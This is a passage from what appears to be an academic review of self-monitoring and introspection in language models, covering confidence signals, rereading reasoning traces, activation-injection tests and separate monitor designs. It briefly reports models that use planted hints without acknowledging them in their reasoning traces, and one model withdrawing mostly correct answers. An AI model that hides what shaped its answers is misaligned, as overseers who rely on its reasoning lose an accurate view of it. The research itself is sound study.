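The argument from trivia questions for a second signal assumes that token probabilities fairly summarize the evidence behind an answer, and often they don't. Suppose a network's evidence leaves no doubt that a treaty was signed in the United States, but the network divides its probability equally between "United States" and "America". Whichever answer it gives will have a probability of only about one half. A later judgment that treated the two wordings as one answer would give a much higher confidence, but it would use only the evidence that produced the answer.

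Multiple-choice questions largely remove this problem, since each option has a single number and the network's probabilities cover all of them. There, the extra part of stated confidence was no longer related to whether the answer was correct. This suggests that some of the apparent second signal in the trivia experiments was the network's original evidence, which the token probabilities had described badly. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and some of the models differ, and a ten-class scale may be too coarse to register a small amount of extra information.

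On the trivia questions, however, Gemma's verdicts separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a d′ of 1.67. The mean log-probability's success rate of 76% corresponds to a d′ of only about 1.0, on the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread. At the same 2% false-alarm rate, the mean log-probability would catch about 15% of the errors, while Gemma caught 31%. The verdict therefore seems to contain information about the truth that the mean log-probability lacks. That information could come from a second reading, or from better use of the first one, as when the network combines different wordings of an answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require estimating the total probability the network assigned to each answer across all its wordings, and testing whether the verdict still adds information.

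Token probabilities are an even worse summary in models that reason before answering. By the time such a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually made that answer almost certain, so the answer's probability is a poor measure of doubts along the way. Kumaran had this probability for seven combinations of reasoning model and question set. In four of them, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the probability did. Stated confidence still predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations he tested.

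Independence is also limited, whatever summary is chosen, because the network answers and judges with the same stored knowledge. If it has learned in training that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" will seem to fit the question when it reads its answer back. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* hints at such shared errors. On a subset of 1,929 questions, Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gemma's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while many of GPT-4o's wrong answers are to questions Gemma had answered correctly. Comparing the two kinds of wrong answer only on questions Gemma missed would better show how far its judgment repeats its mistakes.

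## Is rereading one's own reasoning a way of monitoring oneself?

Gemma judged its trivia answers without reasoning about them in writing. A model that writes a reasoning trace can produce a step on some passes through the network and examine it on later ones. If this counts as self-monitoring, the two levels need only have separate roles, with earlier steps as the object level and later steps as the meta-level.

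Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes four lines:

1. 17 × 24 = 398.
2. Wait, 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68.
3. 340 + 68 = 408, so 398 is wrong.
4. 17 × 24 = 408.

The object level is the work of the passes that produced "398". Later passes start from its results, the digits in the text and the internal vectors at those positions. Monitoring happens on line 3, where the network compares 408 with 398 and the outcome depends on whether line 1 was right. The word "Wait" is not essential. A model that routinely recalculated every product would write the same numbers on line 2 whether or not line 1 was right, and the comparison would still tell the two cases apart.

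Control begins when the model stops using 398 and continues with 408. It can't erase line 1, but the correction changes what follows. If the next task is to subtract 8, the model gets 400 instead of 390.

Nelson and Narens also require a model of the object level, which is harder to find here. The best candidate is the recalculation, which predicts what line 1 should have contained. The network uses that prediction, as Thobani's stricter notion of a model requires. However, the prediction is about numbers, and lines 2 and 3 could equally well be used to check a pocket calculator. Only the words "398 is wrong" concern the earlier step. A richer model would include something about how this network multiplies, for example that it often makes mistakes when it carries. The model in the trace consists only of an answer, a standard and a verdict. Even so, the verdict is a separate state from the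 calculation and can be wrong about it. For example, if the network had miscalculated 340 + 68 as 398, it would have marked line 1 correct.

### Each check can be checked

Because attention reaches only earlier tokens, the passes that write line 3 can use line 1, but no information about this particular check was available when the network wrote "398". This is close to the one-sided relation in Nelson and Narens's framework.

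Whether any monitoring happens depends on what the later steps compute, though, so coming later isn't enough to make a step a meta-level. After line 1, for example, the model might have moved on to 31 × 12. Those passes could also attend to "398", but the new calculation wouldn't require evaluating it.

Line 3 also becomes text as soon as the model has written it. A fifth line might read "408 ÷ 24 = 17, so that is right", which would check lines 2 to 4, or at least their result. The roles can alternate in this way because, in the framework, a process is a meta-level only in relation to another process.

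These alternations don't add further levels. The fifth line is another check of the product, not an assessment of the previous check. In the earlier example of the student who distrusted her confidence about Sydney, the third level was about the second. The equivalent in a trace would be a line such as "I have made two slips in addition so far, so I should do every sum twice."

Another mismatch is that control in the study example acts on an ongoing process, while the passes that wrote line 1 have finished by the time the model generates its objection. We can still call this control if the object level is the task of multiplying 17 by 24 rather than any particular pass. The objection then causes the model to resume the multiplication with new passes through the same weights. Perlis's active logic also corrects itself this way, since its record of a contradiction affects only later steps.

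### Predicting an answer and correcting it

The answer 398 probably came from a carrying error. Multiplying 17 by 4 and carrying 1 instead of 2 gives 58, and 340 + 58 = 398. If the slip was a one-off, perhaps because the program picked an improbable token, a second attempt will probably give 68 and expose the error. But if the weights reliably produce 58, the second attempt will give 398 again and appear to confirm the wrong answer.

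Using a different method can help a model catch its own errors, even with the same weights. To check 17 × 24, it could work out 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17, which gives 408 without using 17 × 4. Whether rereading provides a separate signal therefore depends partly on how the model redoes the work, although some errors will recur whichever method it uses.

Nelson and Narens gave a mental simulation as an example of the meta-level's model. Running the same weights on the same question is about as faithful a simulation as a network could have. This helps the network predict its answer, because the simulation reproduces its errors, but checking whether the answer is right requires avoiding those errors. A network that always takes 17 × 4 to be 58 can perfectly predict that it will answer 398 to 17 × 24, but it can't use the same simulation to discover that 398 is wrong. Many experiments on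 self-knowledge in language models measure prediction, so success in them is weaker evidence of error monitoring than it may seem.

### Anyone could have checked it

The main objection to calling any of this self-monitoring is that line 1 is public. A teacher or another company's model could read it, redo the multiplication and write "398 is wrong". The check doesn't seem to depend on anything that only the first model has, which makes it look more like proofreading.

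Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, raises a similar objection to language models' reports about their internal states. Zakharova thinks these reports rest on public text that could equally support judgments about another system. In the paper's example, a person writes a paragraph about elephants and then tries to tell from its style whether she felt confident or anxious as she wrote. She may well be right, and her mood may well have caused the style. But she has not introspected, because a stranger could reach the same conclusion from the same page.

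In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write something and then estimate its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how readily the program picks less probable tokens. According to Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues examined the task more closely and found that a model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, across the temperature settings they tested. They also found that a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, estimated the temperature just as accurately.

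Based on this work, Aoki and colleagues define a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so. The digits "398" clearly don't meet this definition, because such an observer can reliably recover them from the text.

Other facts about line 1 might be privileged, and rereading could draw on them even though the text is public. Suppose that just before writing the answer, the network gave 408 a probability of 0.6 and 398 a probability of 0.1, and the program happened to pick 398. A reader of the transcript sees only the result. Later passes can attend to the vectors at that position, from which the network computed those probabilities, so they could in principle detect that 398 was an unlikely pick. A different network reading the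 same digits has only its own vectors and probabilities.

A model has this kind of privilege because of its weights, whether or not it wrote the trace. A fresh copy would compute the same vectors from the same text, so it would have just as much access to the trace as the copy that wrote it, even if a researcher had typed line 1.

### Can the input alone give the answer?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using cues in the input. It must also require second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a state that represents something about another of the model's states.

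The first condition needs careful wording. One version of the paper states it in terms of mutual information, I(t; y), which measures how much a text t reduces uncertainty about a label y. The label should depend on the network's activity h(t), and the text should carry little information about it while the activity carries a lot. Taken literally, this is impossible. The text and the fixed weights determine the activity, and the activity determines the label, so no uncertainty about y remains once t is known:

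I(t; y) = H(y) − H(y | t) = H(y) − 0 = H(y).

The text therefore always contains all the information there is about the label. The relevant question is whether an observer without the weights can work out the label, and the experiments test a version of this by giving simple classifiers only the input.

One experiment revisits work by Ji-An and colleagues, who showed Llama sentences with labels calculated from its own internal activity and asked it to label new ones. The sentences described acts such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. Llama did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it can monitor its activity. But the probe they used to calculate the labels had learned to separate wrong acts from acceptable ones, so Llama could have guessed the labels from the meaning of the sentences.

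Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral categories before training the probe. The labels still came from Llama's activity but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also derived labels from the directions in which the activity varied most, without using moral categories. A classifier that saw only the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as Llama did.

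Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each answer appeared in the model's internal activity, sorted the strengths into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the starting vectors for the two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The three classes were equally common, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

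| What had to be predicted | Llama 3 70B | Classifier | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the learned answer | 47% | 49% | 45% | 53% |
| Strength of the prompt's answer | 39% | 51% | 41% | 50% |

These results undermine the tests, but they do not show that the models lack privileged access. A model could use its internal states to solve a problem that an outside observer can solve by other means.

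Aoki and colleagues tried to remove the outside reader's clues. They told four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn, calculated from a probe of their activity. The models had to raise the score without knowing what it measured and without changing a word. The effects were small and inconsistent across the models and three sets of sentences. In one set, the probe's measure of positivity rose whether the score rewarded positive activity, rewarded negative activity or was random. The models could not reliably control a hidden state when the text had to stay the same, whereas in the multiplication they exercise control through the text.

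### Noticing that something is odd

Another experiment is designed to require privileged access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added vectors representing particular concepts to the internal activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected "thought". Some models detected some of the injections and rarely reported one that had not happened. Nothing in the prompt shows whether an injection took place, so someone reading only the prompt would have to guess.

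Singh and colleagues question what the models detected. Every trial with an injection was also unusual, and a general sense that something was odd would have produced the same reports. They therefore added trials in which they insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi or Zurich, but injected nothing into its activity. They tested 32 concepts, and used openly available models because they had no access to the Claude model.

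With only two possible answers, "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labeled the obsessive prompts as injections. That mistake is understandable, because "nothing" did not describe those trials well either. In a more informative test, the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also came close to Lindsey's pattern with two answers but failed with three.

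Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might register a state without knowing where it came from. A general alarm can also be useful, like the conflict signal in Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen's model of the brain. Llama's failure to tell injections from prompts therefore doesn't rule out that some part of it monitors its activity.

Passing the test would not have met the second condition either. If any large vector triggered the sentence "my activations were altered", the network would detect many injections, but the trigger might not represent anything about the network's processing. Singh and colleagues would be more impressed by a signal that covered different kinds of abnormal processing, influenced other behaviour such as hedging, and could be distinguished from side effects like vector size.

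Rereading has almost the opposite properties. When the model writes "398 is wrong", the sentence is clearly about an earlier step and changes what the model does next, but the model needs no privileged access to write it. Singh and colleagues could still object that the sentence is about a number on the page rather than the internal state that produced the number.

### Judging without a written answer

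If models could monitor their work only by rereading it, they should be unable to assess an answer that isn't in front of them. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this on models dating from February 2024 to August 2025, using two games based on research with animals.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose record on 50 earlier questions is in the prompt. The aim is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should pass the teammate any question it would get wrong itself. Ackerman had recorded the model's answers to the same questions beforehand. He compared its decisions with whether those answers were right, controlling statistically for topic, question length and other surface features.

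Many models did better than chance, but the correlation that remained after accounting for surface features never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It therefore explained at most 9% of the remaining variation. The correlation with how widely a model had spread its probabilities over the options was higher, reaching nearly 0.5.

The models were also poor at picking which questions to pass on. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted passing were associated with better performance, not worse. For example, several models passed more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above its better member's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

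A possible answer forming inside the network might compete directly with the option of passing, without anything assessing that answer. Ackerman therefore had some models first decide only whether they would answer, then showed them the question again. The correlations shrank but generally remained.

The Second Chance Game asks for something more specific. The model sees a question from the earlier round, learns that its previous answer was wrong, and must choose a different one. The prompt does not show the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said. Some answers change for no good reason, so Ackerman also measured how often a model changed when the prompt merely claimed that its response had been lost. The score is

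(change rate in the game − change rate after a lost response) / (100% − change rate after a lost response).

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% after a lost response scores 0.5, because the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The best models scored about 0.5. On both multiple-choice sets, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often in the game, in ways that random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain.

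Results from both games suggest that self-monitoring in these models involves more than rereading, and the newer models generally did better. But the models could do little without a written answer. In the second game, reproducing its old answer helps a model avoid it, so making the original mistake again is an advantage, unlike in error correction.

### The best case for privileged access

Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team invented 100 people, each choosing among things such as condos or refrigerators with five measurable attributes, and gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on 5,000 example choices that followed these weights, without showing the models the weights themselves. The models' later choices closely matched the weights, with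 correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. The reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The untrained models' guesses did not correlate (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want in a refrigerator can't explain the result. Training the models to report accurately raised the correlations to about 0.75 for other invented people, and also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

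An outsider could estimate the same weights by collecting enough choices, as the researchers did, so the model has privileged access only compared with someone who sees a single conversation. A more serious limitation is that training may have stored facts about the preferences, which the model later recalled like any other facts. In the same way, a person can know that she is bad at capital cities without noticing anything about the answer she is giving.

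In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, though models struggled to predict long texts such as stories. The first model may have succeeded by computing its response internally and then reporting the requested property of that response. This would require its own weights, but no representation of how it works. Lindsey similarly accepts that models have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but argues that such results do not prove they are aware of their own processing.

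The wider evidence is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (their dispositions to respond). But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which Song and colleagues compared models' judgments of grammar with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also mentions that a model may suppress a sign of introspection in its answer while the sign remains detectable in its output probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks in favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable, which seems fair given how heavily the results depend on the task.

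Researchers also disagree about what to look for inside a model that introspects. Singh and colleagues look for a process separable from the model's ordinary processing, for instance by disrupting reports while leaving behaviour intact. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) instead proposes looking for computational structure shared between making a decision and reporting on it. The two criteria can be compatible, since a report may share some machinery with a decision and need some of its own. But they suit different purposes, because shared structure helps a report reflect what actually produced a decision, while a check on whether the decision was right benefits from some independence.

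### People reread their work too

A student who rereads her exam paper, finds a slip and redoes the line is checking her own work. This is true even though she reads her working as an examiner would, and an examiner could have found the same slip.

Someone who rereads her reasoning during an exam is monitoring herself because the information comes from her own earlier work and her judgment of it changes the work she is still doing. An examiner who marks the paper a week later has the same information but can no longer affect her work, which makes him a spy in Nelson and Narens's sense. If he pointed to a line during the exam, he would exert control, but from outside her. That an outside reader can check her work shows that checking is a general skill, but it doesn't settle whether someone using that skill is checking their own work.

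This reply assumes that self-monitoring doesn't require a special inner view. Nelson and Narens don't require one, and Koriat's experiments suggest that people often judge their memories from cues rather than by inspecting them. Singh and colleagues mention philosophers who hold that people know their own minds partly by the methods they use on other people, or that they answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Line 2 of the trace resembles the second view, since it is about 17 × 24 and not about the model. Singh and colleagues criticize the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their hidden states.

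A more practical weakness of rereading is that the record may leave out what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A model rereading one of the other traces would find an argument for the answer but might find no sign that a hint had decided it.

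It is also uncertain whether models can recognise their own text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies in which models did so more often than chance and an evaluation of ten models in which they rarely did. This makes no difference to the multiplication, because 398 is wrong whoever wrote it. It would matter if the model went on to conclude that it tends to make mistakes when carrying, because that conclusion would be based on someone else's error if a researcher had typed line 1.

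### Self-monitoring without a self

More broadly, Zakharova argues against what she calls the lightweight account of introspection. In the version by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Zakharova replies that functional self-monitoring of this kind is everywhere. The human body regulates sweating and immune responses without introspection. In a house with smart heating, thermostats in every room exchange readings, adjust the temperature and send reports to the owner's phone, but nobody thinks the house introspects.

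The examples are persuasive about introspection, but they don't count against self-monitoring, because Zakharova's complaint is that systems monitor themselves without introspecting. The examples might still make self-monitoring seem too common to be interesting, but fewer systems qualify under Nelson and Narens's framework than the examples suggest. The thermostats mostly monitor rooms. To monitor its own work, the heating system would have to do something like compare its forecasts of how fast the bedroom warms up with what happened, and then rely on those forecasts less when they were wrong. Some quite simple machines could do this, and there is no obvious harm in saying that they monitor themselves.

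Zakharova anticipates the answer that temperatures are not mental states. She points out that the mechanism could be identical either way, and that if someone's mental states happened to match the thermostats, that person could "introspect" under the lightweight account by reading the display. This is awkward for a theory of introspection, but a theory of self-monitoring can accept it, because what a mechanism tracks and changes matters more than how it works. Someone who wears a wristband that measures her concentration, and takes a break when the reading drops, is monitoring herself even though anyone could read the wristband.

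Zakharova also argues that introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject who persists through it. Drawing on the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Derek Parfit, she says that such a subject requires the right causal connections between psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. Different data centres may handle successive steps of one conversation, and on her view only the written record connects the steps. She compares a model's first-person reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of introspection even though the character doesn't exist.

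She may be right that a language model is not a persisting subject, but the check on line 3 doesn't require one. Line 1 only has to influence the check, and the text and the weights are enough for that. If the service moved the computation to another city after line 1, the network would give the same probabilities to everything that followed. A woman with severe amnesia could likewise find a mistake in yesterday's accounts in her notebook and correct it before continuing, without remembering that she had made it. The woman is a persisting subject, but the information reaches her through the notebook.

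Zakharova's remaining argument concerns mistakes about whose mental state one is noticing, which introspection is supposed to rule out. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether she or someone else is hungry. But whoever wrote a reasoning trace can reread line 1 and reasonably ask, "Someone multiplied wrongly, but was it me?" A student who finds an unsigned page of working in her folder can reasonably ask the same question, and she can correct the page without answering it.

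Self-awareness would require the system to represent the mistake as its own and perhaps, if Zakharova is right, to persist as the subject who made it. Self-monitoring requires only that information about the work reaches a state that can be right or wrong about it, and that this state affects how the work continues. The words "398 is wrong" can serve as that state. The words "I was wrong" would also attribute the mistake to the model, and recalculating 17 × 24 could not support that attribution.

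## Does a separate monitor do better than a model checking itself?

If self-monitoring needs a distinct meta-level, a language model should catch more of its errors once engineers add one. The case for adding one is clearest for agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to plan, use tools and react to the results. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual agent as a loop with planning, memory, tools and a control flow that determines the next step. They argue that monitoring a whole run "requires a layer above the object-level loop". In that layer, a monitor would follow the agent's progress, and a controller would step in when the monitor signalled a problem. Without this layer, an agent might combine a web search and a database smoothly at every step but fail to detect that the database is out of date.

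Older research on cognitive architectures, designs for a complete artificial mind, only partly supports this view. One architecture, Soar, set a new subgoal whenever it got stuck, which gave it a kind of meta-level control. But developers of the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what such architectures share, have proposed adding metacognition within the model's existing modules.

Upreti and colleagues report no experiments, and their proposed test could not show that the layer is necessary. The test scores an agent's metacognition from its behaviour, such as whether the agent predicts its own failures and changes strategy, and applies to any system "whatever its internal design". A single network that did these things would score as well as one with a supervisor.

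Oh and Gobet (2025) make a similar theoretical case in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* for monitoring before a model starts to write. They cite a finding that models lose nearly 20% of their accuracy when they begin with a poor approach, because later checking rarely fixes the problem. They don't test their proposal either.

### Doubt without action

Adding a layer would make most sense if models already had useful doubts and did nothing about them. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, looked for this in 20 models, using 524 questions from six areas. In five of the areas, each model answered and then chose to keep or withdraw its answer. The score is

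share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 39.4, and seven other models scored above 20. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though nearly all were right. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether or not they were right.

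Cacioli describes this last pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring. To tell the two apart, researchers would need other evidence that these models had detected their errors.

The sixth area tests this more directly. Before answering, a model could answer alone for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered alone 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers afterwards but doesn't regulate its approach beforehand. But the payoffs suggest a more ordinary explanation. A hint can earn at most 0.5, so a model should answer alone whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet's average credit was 0.91, so it was right on about nine questions in ten. Even perfect use of hints would have added less than 0.05 to its score.

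### A rule for when to try again

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found a similar gap in nine models. The models' confidence ratings predicted which answers were right, but the models did not consistently reason for longer about problems they doubted. The researchers therefore moved control into a program outside the model, which they call a metacognitive harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it works as follows:

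1. The model rates how likely it is to know the answer, without starting to solve the problem.
2. It solves the problem and, in the same call, rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A small classifier takes the two ratings and decides whether to stop or try again, up to four attempts.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, its ratings and its reasons for them, but not its earlier reasoning.
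5. If there are several attempts, a fresh call reads the reasoning behind each one and picks an answer without seeing the ratings.

The same model thus does both the solving and the monitoring, in a single call, and only the control rule is separate. Cao and colleagues compared the harness with other ways of using extra computation on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Average attempts | Accuracy | Cost per question |
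|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | 48.3% | $0.29 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 1.5 | 52.4% | $0.45 |
| Program adds a cue such as "Wait" to prolong the reasoning | 1.0 | 51.5% | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, separate scoring network picks | 4.0 | 49.8% | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model reads all and answers | 4.0 | 53.7% | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 2.4 | 56.9% | $0.78 |

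The harness gained 8.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Making four attempts and combining them with a language model gained 5.3 points without any confidence ratings, so extra computation could account for much of the improvement. The rest might come from the rule, the information given to the model when it tries again, or the selection method in the last call.

A smaller experiment on 100 problems was meant to separate these. The harness got 47.0% right, compared with 44.0% for one attempt. When the program decided at random whether to retry, with the same average number of attempts, it got 45.7%. The rule beat random retries by about one problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the harness runs from 37% to 57%, so the experiment is too small to show that the rule improves accuracy.

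The ratings did contain information. Apparently 76.7% of the first attempts that the rule accepted were right, compared with 42.6% under random stopping. But the ratings mainly distinguished easy problems from hard ones. The typical spread of confidence was 0.048 across attempts at the same problem and 0.270 across problems. Choosing the most confident of four attempts gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as a single attempt. Ratings like these could help decide which problems to spend more time on, but not which of several attempts at a problem to submit.

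The rule also used information that the model lacked. Cao and colleagues fitted the rule to 100 other problems with known answers, so it reflected how often Sonnet is right when it gives a certain pair of ratings. This information comes from the answer key, and the same fitted rule might work just as well inside the model.

Of the methods that used several attempts, the one with the most clearly separate monitor did worst. Cao and colleagues took four attempts by Sonnet and selected one using networks trained to score answers. On the visual problems, this lowered accuracy from 36.1% to 34.0%. The scoring networks had their own weights but probably had less knowledge than Sonnet.

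### Four roles for one model

Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, followed Nelson and Narens's scheme more literally. Their system, MetaCrit, puts every question through four calls to one model, each with a differently worded prompt. The model first drafts an answer. In the monitoring call, it comments on whether the draft is valid but may not rewrite it. In the control call, it uses those comments to criticise and correct the draft, and in the final call it combines all three texts into a reply.

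The main tests of MetaCrit used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, partly because newer ones may have been trained on the test questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the model scored 70.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 94.1% with MetaCrit. On CIAR, 50 problems with misleading premises, its score rose from 24% to 84%.

MetaCrit scored only 75.3% on TruthfulQA without the monitoring call and 76.6% without the control call. These lower scores may not be due to the loss of monitoring or control specifically, because each removal also takes away a quarter of the calls and one of the texts that the final call combines. A fairer comparison would replace the monitoring call with another call, such as one that writes a second draft.

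The comparison with an earlier method, Multi-Expert Prompting, is more informative. This method asks the model to play several experts within a single call, and it scored 89.4% on TruthfulQA and 82% on CIAR. Without a separate monitoring call, it achieved 19 of MetaCrit's 24 points of improvement on TruthfulQA and was one problem behind MetaCrit on CIAR. When Hou and colleagues added just their control call, its TruthfulQA score rose to 94.2%. They also report a relative gain of 17% on CIAR, which would put it at 96%, well above MetaCrit. The gains don't seem to depend on dividing the work exactly as Nelson and Narens's scheme suggests.

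A meta-level can also make results worse. Hou and colleagues ran four other systems with explicit monitoring and control on the same model, and all four scored between 52% and 68% on TruthfulQA, below ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Oh's loop, which was built on the idea of monitoring first, scored lowest. Another method has the model critique and revise its own answers, and adding "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to its prompt lowered its score from 75.9% to 18.2%. A monitor that raises too many false alarms leads the model to abandon correct answers.

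Hou and colleagues attribute MetaCrit's advantage to a monitor that cannot rewrite the draft and a controller that corrects only as much as the monitor's comments warrant. This is plausible, but they did not test a version of MetaCrit that differed only in letting the monitor rewrite. They also say that a separate call makes the evaluation independent, because the monitor receives the draft as something to examine rather than as its own earlier output. The separate call certainly changes whose text the draft appears to be, but both calls use the same weights, so any false belief behind the draft is also available to the monitor.

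### A mistake under someone else's name

That change can make a great difference. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two positions. In one version the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the researcher inserts the sentence into the model's own response and lets it continue. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error / accuracy after the user's error).

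If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when the error is in its own response, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct the errors but often didn't use it.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which are usually polished answers. In several common collections, the typical example has no words that could mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of reasoning traces, the typical example has 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 traces with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason had only a small blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

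Tsui got an even larger effect by adding the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own response without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, about as many as with its reasoning mode on (84.3%). Neither improvement required a second network.

Tsui also looked for this difference in the internal activity of two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. He averaged the difference between activity for errors in the model's response and activity for errors in the user's message, then subtracted that average from the activity at the end of an error in the response. The models then corrected more errors, as if the text had come from the user. "Wait" hardly moved their activity in this direction, so it seems to start a check in a different way. Putting text in the user's message also changes its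 place in the conversation, and Tsui claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship as such.

This offers another explanation for part of MetaCrit's success. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not trained to write long reasoning traces, and MetaCrit gives the model its own draft as input. Passing the draft to a monitor may have worked largely because it prompted the model to check its work, which "Wait" can also do.

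Tsui's main figures concern errors that the researchers planted or took from another source, which the tested model might never have made. When he took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing an error to the user can get a model to recheck its work, but it usually still misses its own errors.

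### Monitors that share their mistakes

Two copies of one model are two parts with nearly one signal. The four attempts in Cao and colleagues' study give an idea of how much they share. Sonnet solved 48.3% of the problems in one attempt. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would all fail only

0.517⁴ ≈ 7%

of the time, and at least one would succeed on 93% of the problems. In fact, at least one of four succeeded on 60.5%. Most problems that defeated Sonnet once defeated it every time. Some problems are simply harder than others, which is enough to produce this pattern, but it makes little difference to a monitor whether it fails because of a shared misconception or a shared lack of skill.

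*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested how well small models judge their own answers. Each of five models, with up to 8 billion weights, chose the option whose words it gave the highest average probability, then read its choice and judged it true or false. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, Qwen 7B's judgments ranked right answers above wrong ones 88.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the probabilities used to make the choice. On TruthfulQA, the improvement was much smaller, from 59.3% to 66.7%. With one version of the prompt, TinyLlama scored 36.3% on TruthfulQA, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rate its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones.

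Phalod suggests that errors on ARC-Challenge may often be slips, while errors on TruthfulQA may reflect misconceptions stored in the model, which a second look would tend to repeat. The two datasets also differ in other ways. The large gain on ARC-Challenge also overstates the value of the second look, because averaging the log-probabilities of an option's words is a poor summary of what the model knows. Adding them up, with no second look, was often the better guide on TruthfulQA.

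MetaCrit's large gain on TruthfulQA seems to contradict this. One possible explanation is that a model has often learned both a popular myth and its correction. It would then recall the myth when asked about it, but recall the correction when asked what is wrong with an answer. The same weights would supply a partly separate signal because the question is different.

Using a different model as the monitor still leaves many shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

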